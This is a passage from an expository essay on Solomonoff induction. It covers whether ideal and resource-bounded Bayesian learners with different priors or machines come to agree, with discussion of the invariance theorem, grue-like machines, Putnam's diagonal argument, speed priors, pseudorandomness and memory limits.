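Blackwell and Dubins proved no rate of convergence, but their condition, absolute continuity, is closely related to the finite bound on total error in Solomonoff's theorem. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, cite a classical result by Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev about learners who give every finite string positive probability. For such learners, absolute continuity holds exactly when their one-step disagreements, measured by a squared distance much like Hutter's, add up to a finite total with probability one. Solomonoff's theorem also gives a limit on this total in advance, in terms of description length.

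Merging theorems are the standard reply to the complaint that Bayesian conclusions depend on arbitrary priors. But they cover only people whose priors already agree on what is possible, and Huttegger and colleagues accept that their own conditions are substantive for this reason. Solomonoff learners don't have to share assumptions with each other, provided the world is computable. Each learner then gives positive probability to everything that could happen in the world, whichever machine it uses. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins therefore applies to each learner and the true world, at least if we normalise the learner first.

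Two Solomonoff learners could disagree thoroughly about which theories are simple and still come to make the same predictions, even though Bach and others put Occam's razor at the centre of Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that these learners are provably reliable because of dominance, which doesn't depend on reading the weights as a preference for short programs. One can also write a Solomonoff learner as a weighted average over possible worlds, and any computable choice of positive weights gives a Solomonoff learner on some machine. The weights have to add up to no more than one, so they can't stay large over infinitely many worlds, but the favoured worlds don't have to look simple to us. A world's weight determines how much error the learner is allowed in that world, and any positive weight makes that amount finite.

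### Which streams lead to agreement?

A result that holds with probability one can still have exceptions. A fair coin could land heads forever, and a learner watching it would become more and more confident that the coin has two heads. The theory of algorithmic randomness defines which individual streams are typical of a world and which are flukes.

The usual definition comes from the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf. It uses computable tests that flag suspicious streams at stricter and stricter levels, so that the streams a test flags at level n have a total probability of at most 2^(−n). A stream is Martin-Löf random for a given world if no such test flags it at every level. For a fair coin, the all-heads stream is not random, because one such test flags at level n every stream that starts with n heads.

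Leonid Levin found an equivalent definition that uses the universal prior. A stream is Martin-Löf random for μ if M_U(x) is at most some fixed multiple of μ(x) for every initial segment x of the stream. A Solomonoff learner watching a random stream therefore never finds an explanation that beats the truth by more than a constant factor.

In her dissertation, *Patterns and probabilities*, the philosopher Francesca Zaffora Blando studied learners whose priors a program can compute. She showed that the algorithmically random streams are exactly the ones that ensure that such a learner's beliefs converge to the truth, and that randomness also leads such learners to merge. Her later paper with Huttegger and Walsh gives an exact version for predictions of the next bit. It covers a computable world and all the computable learners that start close enough to it, meaning that the average of the logarithm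 in step 1 of the proof stays below some limit. (As in the rest of their paper, the world and the learners give every finite string positive probability.) A stream is Martin-Löf random for that world exactly when, along that stream, the relative entropy between the world and each of these learners adds up to a finite total. So one could define a typical stream as one on which the predictions of all these learners converge to the world's probabilities.

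The same is not true of Solomonoff learners. No program can compute a universal prior, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In 2003 Hutter still considered it an open question whether a Solomonoff learner converges on every Martin-Löf random stream, and he showed that dominance alone could not settle it. He used the example of a much simpler learner that considers only two coins, one with a 1/4 chance of heads and one with a 1/2 chance. Some streams fall between the two, and neither coin ever fits the data better than the other by more than a constant factor. By this learner's standards such a stream is typical of both coins, but the learner's predictions cannot converge to both coins' probabilities.

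Huttegger and colleagues report that Solomonoff learners are now known not to converge on every stream, and that nobody has yet found an exact description of the streams on which they do. Sterkenburg adds that, for any two Solomonoff learners, there are streams on which their predictions never converge. In any given computable world such streams have a total probability of zero, so I would not worry much about meeting one. But because they exist, the theorem describes only what almost always happens in a computable world, not what happens on every possible series of observations.

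### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the world is computable and that both learners have unlimited computing power, receive the same stream of data, and observe the world without acting on it.

The proof requires both learners to receive the same stream, because the triangle inequality compares each learner's predictions with the same true probabilities, given the same past. If one learner receives a telescope's output and the other a microphone's, each will come to predict its own stream well. But they will have no common next observation to agree about, and the proof does not connect their predictions.

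Step 1 assumes that the world is computable. Sterkenburg calls this an inductive assumption that is hard to evaluate, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked that nature, as far as he knew, wasn't subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians face. The assumption covers every physical theory whose probabilities people can calculate. In some cases it is stronger than necessary. If a coin's chance of heads is an uncomputable number, the coin isn't a computable world, but the learner's average error still shrinks to zero, because the learner gives weight to computable coins whose chances of heads are arbitrarily close to the real coin's.

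A weaker result holds even if we assume nothing about the world. Suppose we score predictors by the logarithm of the probability they gave to each bit that occurred, a common way to score forecasts. Sterkenburg proves that, on every stream, the total score of a learner who averages over a set of predictors is worse than that of any one of them by at most a fixed amount, which depends only on that predictor's starting weight. A Solomonoff learner's total score is therefore never much worse than the best computable predictor's. But two learners with nearly equal scores may still give different probabilities for the next bit.

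Unlimited computing power is necessary because no program can compute M_U. The same three philosophers argue in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (2025) that computable priors are a more realistic model of a reasoner. But no computable learner can learn to predict every computable world. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that repeatedly calculates the predictor's next prediction and prints a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The program's output is a computable stream that the predictor never learns to predict.

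The same trick would make a Solomonoff learner fail forever too. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only computable worlds, because generating the trick stream requires the learner's predictions, and those can't be computed. But it does show why the learners must only observe. Forecasts can affect share prices, unlike the weather, and a world that responds to an uncomputable learner's predictions may itself stop being computable. Two learners that act differently will also soon see different data.

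## When do two Solomonoff learners keep disagreeing?

In a computable world, two Solomonoff learners can disagree only a limited number of times, but the limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe that world on each learner's machine. A world that takes 100 bits on one machine might take 400 on another, or 400 million, in which case the disagreements could outlast both learners' civilisations. The theorem usually given as a reason not to worry about this, which relates description lengths on different machines, is less reassuring than people often suppose.

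### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Suppose a machine U can imitate a machine V once it has read a translation program of c bits. Then whatever V prints from a program of n bits, U can print from n + c bits, by reading the translation program first. So for every string x:

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x)

V can also imitate U, though the translation program may have a different length. So for any string, the description lengths on the two machines differ by at most the length of the longer translation program, a result known as the invariance theorem.

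Sterkenburg points out that a lot depends on whether we choose the machines or the string first. If we choose two machines and then look at longer and longer strings, the translation constant matters less and less. For example, 400 bits spread over a million observations come to 0.0004 bits each. But if we start with the string, we can choose two machines that give it description lengths as far apart as we like.

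Müller gives an example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Let s be the result of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, s almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits, so its probability is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if its input begins with 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the input on the ordinary machine. This machine is universal, because it can run any program for the ordinary machine once a 1 is added to the front. But half of all inputs begin with 0, so it gives s a probability of more than one half. The second machine can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, but the program that makes the ordinary machine imitate the second is about a million bits long, because it has to contain s.

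If the world produces s, the learner on the second machine favours the right bit every time, while the learner on the ordinary machine can only guess and gets about half a million bits wrong. At one bit a second, they would disagree for more than eleven days. A longer s would make them disagree for longer, so no single limit on the number of disagreements holds for every pair of machines.

Even for a fixed pair of learners, the invariance theorem barely constrains how their predictions of the next bit compare. A learner predicts the bit after x by comparing the probability of x followed by 0 with the probability of x followed by 1. One of these might be four times the other, but a translation constant of 400 bits allows each to change by a factor of up to 2^400 on the other machine. We therefore can't infer from the theorem alone which bit the other learner favours. For that we need the convergence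 proof, which only applies in the long run.

Some differences remain even after the predictions have converged. In his 2018 dissertation, *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg describes two learners that each give a starting weight of 0.9 to a different endless stream. If the stream that the first learner weighted heavily occurs, both learners come to predict it well. But the first learner's prior gave the data so far a probability of at least 90%. Once enough data has arrived, the second learner's prior will have given it little more than 10% at best, and more data never closes this gap.

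### The grue machine

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem. He called an object "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first observed after that date. Which prediction comes from the simpler hypothesis depends on the words a person starts with. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler to us because we need a date to define "grue", but someone whose first words were "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green".

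Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares two kinds of universal machine. On what he calls a natural machine, a stream of 0s has a shorter program than a stream that switches from 0s to 1s. On a "gruesome" machine, the switching stream has the shorter program. Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to prefer the natural machine.

Suppose on U the law "always 0" takes 10 bits, and the law "0 until step one million, then 1" takes 40. We can build a grue-like machine V from U. If the input begins with a certain 10-bit code, V prints 0s until step one million, then 1s. If it begins with a certain 30-bit code, V runs the rest of the input on U. V does nothing with any other input. On V the switching law takes 10 bits, and "always 0" takes 40, which is the 30-bit code plus the 10-bit program for U.

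Both learners now watch a stream of 0s. Counting only the shortest program for each law, the learner on U initially considers "always 0" 2^30 (about a billion) times as probable as the switch, while the learner on V favors the switch by about the same factor. Both laws predict with certainty that the first 999,999 observations will be 0s, so those observations don't change either learner's odds.

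Nobody could tell this from their predictions. Each learner has a 10-bit program that fits everything so far, so each favours the wrong bit at most 10 times. The two therefore favour different bits at most 20 times in 999,999 steps.

If the bit at step one million is 0, the switching law is ruled out, and all of V's remaining programs begin with the 30-bit code. The code reduces all their weights by the same factor, so from then on the two learners make identical predictions. If the bit is 1, the learner on U must drop "always 0", but the switching law takes 40 bits on U, so this learner will favour the wrong bit at most 40 times in total. Either way, the disagreement ends quickly once there is evidence that bears on it. But we could just as well have built V with the switch at step one trillion, and the evidence would then not arrive until that step.

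This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem that such learners eventually agree even about the infinite future, because the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. Until step one million, the two learners agree about the next bit but hold opposite views about the law and most of the bits to come. Similarly, a human and an alien might forecast eclipses equally well for a thousand years and still expect different things the year after. A claim that two learners make the same predictions therefore applies to a particular period, and their agreement during that period doesn't guarantee that they will agree later.

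Probably no real creature has a prior like V's, but that doesn't follow from universality. Natural selection can't easily explain it either, because a creature that expects the switch does just as well as its neighbours until the switch is due. Perhaps a brain needs extra machinery to store an arbitrary date, and machinery with no current use rarely evolves. That would be a good reason to expect aliens not to have such priors, but it would be a fact about how brains evolve, not a consequence of universality. Neth grants for the sake of argument that convergence makes Solomonoff's method objective in some sense, but he still finds no argument in convergence for expecting the next emerald to be green rather than grue after any finite number of emeralds.

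### Streams on which learners never agree

Sterkenburg proves in his dissertation that for every universal machine there is another universal machine, and a stream on which the predictions of the two corresponding Solomonoff learners never converge. His 2026 chapter slightly overstates this result by describing it as covering every pair of learners. Suppose U is a universal machine, and V inverts every bit of its input and then runs U on the result. Fair coin flips are still fair after inversion, so U and V have the same universal prior, and their learners always make the same predictions.

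It is hard to construct a stream on which two Solomonoff learners disagree forever, because their total scores always stay close. Under log loss, a learner loses one bit when it gave 50% probability to what happened, more when it gave less, and nothing when it gave 100%. By the invariance theorem, the two learners' total losses never differ by more than the translation constant on any stream. So if they disagree forever, their gains and losses relative to each other have to cancel out.

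Suppose that at every odd step the first learner gives 60% probability to the bit that comes next and the second gives it 50%, and that they swap at every even step. The first learner takes a 0.26-bit lead at each odd step and loses it at the next step. Their predictions differ by ten percentage points at every step, but neither learner is ever more than 0.26 bits ahead.

In a computable world, the convergence proof shows that two Solomonoff learners have probability zero of disagreeing forever. There are only countably many universal machines, and countably many events of probability zero together have probability zero. So with probability one, the Solomonoff learners on every universal machine come to agree with the world's probabilities, and therefore with one another. But there is no date by which they all agree, because for any date there is a grue machine whose switch comes later.

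No program can print a stream on which two Solomonoff learners keep disagreeing, because both would come to predict any stream that a program can print. Such a stream needn't look odd, though. Sterkenburg's proof relies on one that Marcus Hutter and Andrej Muchnik constructed in 2007, on which some Solomonoff learner's predictions fail to converge. It is Martin-Löf random, so it passes every computable test of whether it is typical.

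Simpler learners agree more reliably than Solomonoff learners do. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied a family of them that differ only in a number λ. After h heads in n tosses, such a learner assigns a probability of (h + λ/2) / (n + λ) to heads on the next toss, so a learner with a larger λ moves away from one half more slowly. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, a learner with a λ of 2 gives 60% and one with a λ of 100 gives 55%. After 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, they give 60.0% and 59.9%. Sterkenburg notes that any two of Carnap's learners converge on every stream.

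Carnap learners can also learn much less than Solomonoff learners. A Carnap learner only counts heads and tails, so if a coin strictly alternates, the learner will always give heads a probability of about 50% on the next toss. A Solomonoff learner would pick up the pattern. It can also consider more complicated patterns, so two Solomonoff learners have more to disagree about.

### Worlds that no program can calculate

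The proof that lasting disagreement has probability zero covers only computable worlds. A world that always produces one of the streams on which two learners never converge is not computable, and in it the two learners are certain to disagree forever.

Defenders of Solomonoff's method have an answer for such worlds, but it concerns whether the method succeeds rather than whether learners agree. Any method that a person or machine could follow is presumably a program, so perhaps we should only ask whether some program would do better than Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which accepted that nobody can prove in advance that induction will work and tried to show instead that it works if any method does.

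A Solomonoff learner passes a test of this kind because its total log loss is never much worse than any computable rival's. If it gives the rival a starting weight of 2^(−50), it loses at most 50 bits more than the rival, the same as guessing 50 coin tosses that the rival already knew. This limit holds however long they keep predicting, even if no program can calculate the world's probabilities.

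Likewise, if the translation constant between two Solomonoff learners is 1,000 bits, their average losses over a million observations differ by at most 0.001 bits per observation. This is true in every world, so someone who cared only about average loss would have little reason to prefer either learner in the long run.

But the two learners can have almost the same average score without making the same predictions, for example if one predicts 50% while the other predicts 60%, and they keep swapping. According to Sterkenburg, an averaging learner isn't guaranteed to converge to the right predictions on a stream, even if one of the predictors it averages over does.

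Not every uncomputable world leads to lasting disagreement. If a coin's chance of heads is an uncomputable number, both learners' average errors still shrink to zero. Their predictions may still differ occasionally, but the average difference shrinks too. So if the world isn't computable, agreement is no longer guaranteed and depends on the particular world.

### Attempts to find a natural machine

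If one universal machine were clearly the right one, every ideal learner could use it and these disagreements would not arise. Sterkenburg quotes Solomonoff, who wrote in 2009 that he had long considered the dependence on a machine a serious flaw and had looked for an objective choice. He eventually gave up and came to see the choice as a way to give the learner prior information. This makes sense mathematically, because choosing a machine amounts to choosing starting weights for the possible worlds.

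Müller tried to remove the dependence on the choice of machine by using the fact that unnatural machines are hard to simulate. The ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate the machine with s built in, which needs only one bit to simulate the ordinary machine. If machines simulated one another at random, the ordinary machine should therefore appear much more often.

To make this precise, he defined a random walk from machine to machine. Feeding a 0 to a universal machine turns it into a new machine, which treats any further input as the original would if a 0 came first. Feeding the original a 1 instead gives a second new machine, and at least one of the two is universal. The walk moves to the universal one, or to either with equal probability if both are universal, and then repeats the procedure from there. If the walk spent a definite share of its time at each machine in the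 long run, these shares would measure how natural the machines are. We could then average all the universal priors, weighted by these shares, to get a prior that didn't depend on any particular machine.

Müller proved that no such shares exist for the set of all machines. He constructed an infinite series of universal machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches one along the series. He compares them to a computer virus, because each imitates many slightly modified copies of itself. Once the walk reaches this series, it has a positive probability of following the series forever.

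Some smaller sets of machines do have long-run shares, but then we have to choose a set. Suppose we take a set that works and swap two outputs on all its machines, so that they print s wherever they used to print a million 0s, and vice versa. The new machines imitate one another exactly as easily as the originals did, so they form an equally good set, but on them s is simple and a million 0s is complex. Müller concludes that any attempt to eliminate the dependence on a machine will leave at least this ambiguity. In his later paper *Law without law* (2017), he picks an arbitrary universal machine and defines everything relative to it.

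The proof covers only the random walk. There is an argument, but no theorem, that every other attempt must fail too, and it is strong against any method that looks only at how easily machines imitate one another. Someone could instead prefer machines with few parts, or machines that are easy to build under our laws of physics. Counting parts doesn't help much, because we would first have to decide what counts as a part, and "prints s" could be one. The appeal to physics seems more promising. Sterkenburg allows that there may be a good independent argument for a most natural machine, but thinks such arguments look suspiciously like arguments for particular assumptions about the world. If physics did give humans and aliens similar priors, they would agree early on mostly because they evolved in the same universe, rather than because computation is universal.

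### Learners who rule out different things

Solomonoff learners avoid one bad kind of disagreement, because none of them gives probability zero to anything that another gives a positive probability. Other Bayesian learners can disagree in this way. Suppose one observer is certain that a coin is fair, while a second gives a 90% probability to its being fair and 10% to its landing heads two times in three. At first, their probabilities for any event, however far in the future, differ by at most ten percentage points.

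If the coin is fair, the second observer grows more certain of it and the two come to agree. If the coin is biased, they might see 67 heads in the first 100 tosses. The second observer is then about 98% sure that the coin is biased and that two thirds of all tosses will be heads in the long run. The first is still certain that the coin is fair, so it attributes the result to luck and gives that long-run claim a probability of zero. More tosses push them further apart, although they see the same evidence and both apply Bayes' rule correctly. The second observer could have said from the start that there was a 10% chance of their disagreement growing like this.

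Neth reports that Nielsen and Stewart proved a general version in 2018. If one learner gives a positive probability to some event that another gives probability zero, the first must also give a positive probability to the two of them "polarizing". Two learners polarize if, as they learn the same things, the largest gap between their probabilities for any event approaches 100 percentage points.

Solomonoff learners avoid this because they give every program some probability, which no real learner can do. By Putnam's argument, every computable learner fails to learn some computable stream, and Neth shows that the learner gives that stream probability zero. Different learners can rule out different streams. For example, a learner that treats every bit as a fair coin toss gives probability zero to an endless run of 0s, while another computable learner might give that run probability one half.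 If the 0s keep coming, the second learner will soon be almost certain that they will never stop, but the first will still give the next bit a 50% chance of being 1.

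## What survives when time and memory are limited?

Real learners have to rule out some computable streams, so they lose the guarantee of agreement that Solomonoff learners have. Two of them can observe the same computable world forever and never agree. They may still agree about many worlds, and their limits sometimes lead them to the same ideas. How far they agree depends on what each can calculate and remember, and on what it is trying to learn.

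### A stream to defeat any predictor

In Sterkenburg's reconstruction of the 1963 argument, Hilary Putnam set two conditions for a universal method of induction. The method should eventually detect every pattern that a program can produce, and it should itself be a program, so that someone could use it. Putnam proved that no method meets both conditions. He was arguing against Carnap, whose learner with a λ of 2 is a good example. After seeing h ones in n bits, it gives the next bit a probability of (h + 1) / (n + 2) of being 1.

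One stream that defeats the learner starts with a 0. Each later bit is a 1 if the learner, given the bits so far, assigns a probability below one half to a 1, and a 0 otherwise.

| Stream so far | Learner's probability of 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

The result is 010101..., a pattern that a child would spot. The learner never gives more than 50% to the bit that comes next.

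The recipe works for any computable predictor, and a program can follow it, so the stream is computable. (If the program can only approximate the predictor's probabilities, it can print a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 51%, and the argument still works.) The predictor gives every bit after the first a probability of at most one half, so its probability for the first n bits is at most 2^(−(n−1)), and its probability for the endless stream is zero.

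We could repair Carnap's learner by adding "the bits alternate" to its hypotheses. But the repaired learner is also a program, so the recipe produces a new stream that defeats it. The stream that defeats a more sophisticated predictor will look much less simple. Generating it also takes slightly more computation than running the predictor, since finding each bit involves running the predictor. So a learner with a little more time might well predict the stream that defeats a slower one.

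The weather doesn't depend on anyone's forecasts, so nature is unlikely to produce exactly the stream that Putnam's recipe gives, though an opponent in a guessing game who had studied the predictor could produce it on purpose. But there are usually many other streams that a learner never learns. Carnap's learner, for example, never learns 001001001...

### Approximating the ideal learner

Defenders of Solomonoff's method usually answer that real learners can approximate it. A learner might consider only programs up to a certain length, run each for a limited number of steps, and raise both limits as it gets more computing power. Solomonoff called his method a kind of "gold standard" for induction systems.

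Neth's dilemma is that one defense of Solomonoff induction undercuts another. Critics complain that the universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, and defenders reply that all Solomonoff learners converge. But nobody can run a Solomonoff learner, so defenders also say that we can run approximations. These approximations are computable, so two of them may rule out different streams, and the proof of convergence then no longer covers them.

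The grue machine shows how this can happen. On the ordinary machine U, the law "always 0" takes 10 bits and the law that switches to 1s at step one million takes 40. On V, these lengths are swapped. Suppose the learners on both machines ignore programs longer than 30 bits, and each keeps a fair coin as a fallback so that it can always make a prediction. The learner on V then rules out "always 0".

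If the world produces only 0s, one of the simplest possibilities, two ideal learners would make identical predictions after step one million. The limited learner on V has to drop the switching law at that step and is left with only the coin, so from then on it gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 0. The limited learner on U is almost certain of a 0 every time. Raising the limit to 40 bits would solve the problem for these two machines, but that limit would be too low if we had built V with a code of 1,000 bits instead of 30.

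Neth considers requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same things. The approximations would then converge, but only because they shared an assumption about the world beyond its being computable. Solomonoff designed his method to avoid such assumptions. A referee suggested that the approximations might only be tools for reporting a person's real, uncomputable probabilities. Neth replies that a physical agent can probably only represent and act on computable ones.

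Sterkenburg agrees with Neth and adds that a forecaster also needs a way to decide when to stop improving an estimate. Someone forecasting tomorrow's weather, for example, has to stop at some point tonight. If a program can decide when, the whole procedure is a program, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, nobody has a procedure to follow.

The forecaster also can't tell how accurate the current estimate is. Suppose a program could approximate a Solomonoff learner's probability for the next bit with estimates that only rise towards the true value. A second program could then print 1s until the estimate for another 1 passed 50%, print a single 0, and repeat. The estimate would always pass 50% eventually, because a stream that continued with 1s forever would be computable and the learner would learn it. The second program would therefore print a computable stream on which the learner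 gave the wrong bit a probability above 50% infinitely often, which the convergence theorem rules out. So the estimates must sometimes fall as well as rise, and a forecaster who sees 80% doesn't know whether the next revision will be up or down.

It is doubtful whether "approximation" even means much here. Sterkenburg points out that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, given a suitable choice of universal machine and limits. Premise 3 was that capable learners approximate the ideal one. In this sense incapable learners do too, so the premise gives us no reason to expect any two learners to agree.

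But learners may still agree without a guarantee that they will. If two Bayesian learners both give some weight to the true world, both will learn to predict it well, whatever else they have ruled out. So it would help to find a large class of worlds that many learners could all include among their hypotheses.

### Leaving out the slow worlds

One candidate is the class of worlds that a program can calculate fairly quickly. In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior", which favours programs that are fast as well as short. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a variant that divides each program's usual weight by the number of steps it takes:

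weight of a program = 2^(−length) / number of steps

Doubling a program's running time therefore halves its weight, just as adding one bit to its length does. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the world's stream and needs n² steps for the first n bits. Its weight after n bits is 2^(−100) / n², so by the same reasoning as for a Solomonoff learner, the speed-prior learner predicts the wrong bit at most 100 + 2 log₂ n times. This limit is about 140 errors in the first million bits and 180 in the first trillion, while a Solomonoff learner's limit stays at 100.

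Two speed-prior learners on different machines therefore agree most of the time about such a world. If the same stream needs a 400-bit program and n³ steps on the second machine, its learner makes at most 460 mistakes in the first million bits, and the two learners favour different bits at most 600 times. Since machines can usually simulate one another with only a polynomial slowdown, a world that is fast to compute on one is also fast on the other. The limit on disagreements now keeps growing with the stream, but so slowly that disagreements make up a shrinking share of the predictions.

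Filan and colleagues also cover worlds with randomness, provided a program can calculate their probabilities to within a constant factor in polynomial time. Over n predictions, the learner's loss exceeds that of someone who knows the true probabilities by an amount that grows no faster than the square root of n log n. They prove a guarantee for Schmidhuber's original prior only in worlds without randomness.

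The speed-prior learner is itself very slow. The best method that Filan and colleagues found for calculating their prior takes doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2^n) steps for n bits, which is about 10^308 steps for ten bits. Putnam's argument shows that no polynomial-time method can exist, for this learner or any other that can predict every fast world. If the learner ran in polynomial time, so would the program that prints the stream that defeats it. The learner would then make a mistake at nearly every step, which is impossible because it can make only a few mistakes in such a world.

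### Random to one learner, predictable to another

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long stream that looks random. Suppose a generator that takes 2,000 bits to describe turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The stream then has a program of about 2,256 bits, so a Solomonoff learner favours the wrong bit for at most about 2,256 of the million.

Trying every seed would take a real learner far too long, because there are about 10^77 of them, and a computer that tested a billion billion a second would need more than 10^51 years. By the usual definition of a good generator, no method that runs in polynomial time predicts the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues mention in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that the programming library JAX makes its random numbers with a generator of this kind, which encrypts the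 numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

Two bounded learners who watch the stream agree perfectly, since both give every bit a 50% chance. But an alien who had chosen the seed would predict every bit, while a human with an equally good computer and the same million bits of data could only guess. They differ because the alien knows the 256-bit seed, which the human can't recover from the data even though the data determine it.

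Nobody has proved that good generators exist. They depend on one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. A familiar candidate is multiplying two large primes, which seems hard to reverse, at least on ordinary computers. Most of modern cryptography also depends on one-way functions.

In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin connected this question with universal induction by studying "universal extrapolation", a bounded counterpart of Solomonoff's method in which a learner continues a string roughly as the fast programs that could have printed it would. According to *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), they proved that universal extrapolation is infeasible if and only if one-way functions exist. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines the task as running a randomised program backwards. Given the program's output,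 the learner must pick uniformly at random among the sequences of coin flips that could have led to it. Anyone who could do this for every fast program could also recover the seeds of pseudorandom generators.

*Learning with Simulators* (2026) reports a result by Hirahara and Nanashima that, under an assumption like the nonexistence of one-way functions, a learner could efficiently learn any sequence generated by a time-limited process. But *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) calls the assumption seemingly implausible, and most cryptographers would agree. So if the cryptography behind online banking is as secure as we think, no fast learner can come close to the ideal in every world generated by a fast process.

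### How much structure an observer can find

Finzi and colleagues propose a way to measure what a bounded observer can learn from data. They consider all the programs that can calculate probabilities for the data within a time limit. They add each program's length to the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. The length of the program with the smallest total is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure the observer can find. The rest of that total is the "time-bounded entropy", the part that still looks random to that observer.

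In the million-bit stream, an observer with unlimited time and memory finds about 2,000 bits of structure (the generator) and 256 bits of randomness (the seed). Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer limited to polynomial time finds almost no structure in the output of a good generator, and nearly one bit of randomness per bit of output.

They also tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change by a fixed rule, such as Wolfram's rule 30. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps after a random start. With rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models soon learned all there was to learn. With rule 30 they made no progress, and with rule 54 they kept improving with more computing power. The three rules are equally short, so an observer with unlimited time and memory would find about the same small amount of structure in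 each.

Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. In a further experiment, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that worked through the rows in between. When computing power was scarce, direct prediction worked better, and the models that used it learned more structure as their computing power grew. The researchers interpret this as the models learning to recognise the travelling patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the row-by-row models suddenly did better, and the measured structure fell sharply, probably because these models had learned the short rule itself.

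If this interpretation is right, the weaker observer needs more concepts than the stronger one. In a world that ran on rule 54, a physicist might make predictions by studying the travelling patterns, while an alien with a much faster brain might calculate the next rows directly and never notice the patterns. Both would predict the world well. Finzi and colleagues think such cases are uncommon, and that with natural data more computing power usually reveals more structure. Either way, a difference in computing power would affect what the two observers knew.

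The order of the data also matters for a bounded learner. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Games with the final position first were harder to predict, and with enough computing power the models learned more structure from them. After further training on new tasks, these models solved chess puzzles about as well as the models trained with the moves first, and were better at judging which side was ahead. In theory, an unlimited learner gets almost the same total information from either order.

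These measurements are rough. The quicker method of estimating epiplexity typically gives values several times larger than the more rigorous one, although the two mostly rank datasets alike. Epiplexity also measures only how much structure a learner finds, so two learners with the same score might have found different structure.

### Too little memory

A shortage of memory can leave two learners with different knowledge even when both have plenty of time, and the proof doesn't depend on one-way functions. In parity learning, a learner tries to work out a hidden string of n random bits from a series of examples. Each example gives a random n-bit question and its answer, which is 1 if the question and the hidden string both have a 1 in an odd number of places, and 0 otherwise. If the hidden string is 1011 and the question is 0110, they share a 1 only in the third place, so the answer is 1.

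With enough memory, the learner can solve this with school algebra. Each example is an equation, and slightly more than n of them are enough to work out the hidden string. But the learner has to store about n equations with n coefficients each, which takes roughly n² bits. A learner with less memory can hold a single guess at the hidden string, test it on new examples, and move on to the next guess when it fails. That takes little more than n bits, but the learner may have to try up to 2^n guesses.

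*Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) proves that no method in between is much better. Any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n, the length of the hidden string. The formal theorem covers any fraction of n² below 1/20, and Raz notes that a careful version of the algebra needs only about n²/4 bits. For a 1,000-bit string, n²/25 is 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. The theorem doesn't specify the rate of exponential growth, so we can't use it to calculate how many examples a learner with less memory than that would need.

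Suppose two learners watch the same examples, but only one has enough memory for the algebra. After a little over n examples, that learner answers every new question correctly. If the other has less than n²/25 bits of memory and n is large, it is still guessing, and it would need exponentially many examples to find the hidden string. Both could eventually learn the same string, but in any realistic amount of time their predictions will differ.

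The proof assumes that learners can't go back to an example they haven't stored. Egan's notebook would count as memory here, so a person with enough paper could do the algebra. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) reports a theorem by Garg, Raz and Tal that applies even to learners that go through the examples twice. If their memory grows more slowly than n^1.5, the number of examples they need still grows faster than any fixed power of n.

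### What is worth remembering

A learner that can't remember everything has to choose what to keep, and a good choice depends on what it needs the knowledge for. Suppose two agents each have one bit of memory. Both see an object that is red or blue and round or square, with all four combinations equally likely, and then the object disappears. One agent earns a reward for naming its colour and the other for naming its shape. The first does best by storing the colour, and the second by storing the shape. Although they saw the same object and used their memories perfectly, they end up knowing nothing in common about it.

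The difference in rewards can be tiny. Suppose the first agent is asked about colour 51% of the time and shape 49%. If it stores the colour and guesses the shape, it answers 75.5% of the questions correctly. The best way to keep some information about both is to store whether the object was, say, both red and round, which gives 75%. If the percentages are reversed for the second agent, it should store the shape.

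With a second bit of memory, both agents can store both facts and answer every question, so the difference disappears. Agents that are only ever asked one kind of question could also store both facts, but they would have no reason to.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar effect in agents that plan with a model of their world. Such an agent evaluates a policy, or way of behaving, by adding the reward it expects now to the value it places on the situation it expects next. Two models are "value equivalent" if they give the same results for all the policies and valuations the agent uses. The agent can use either, even if one is badly wrong about everything else. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), notes that an agent can learn value-equivalent models that leave out whatever is irrelevant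 to its task.

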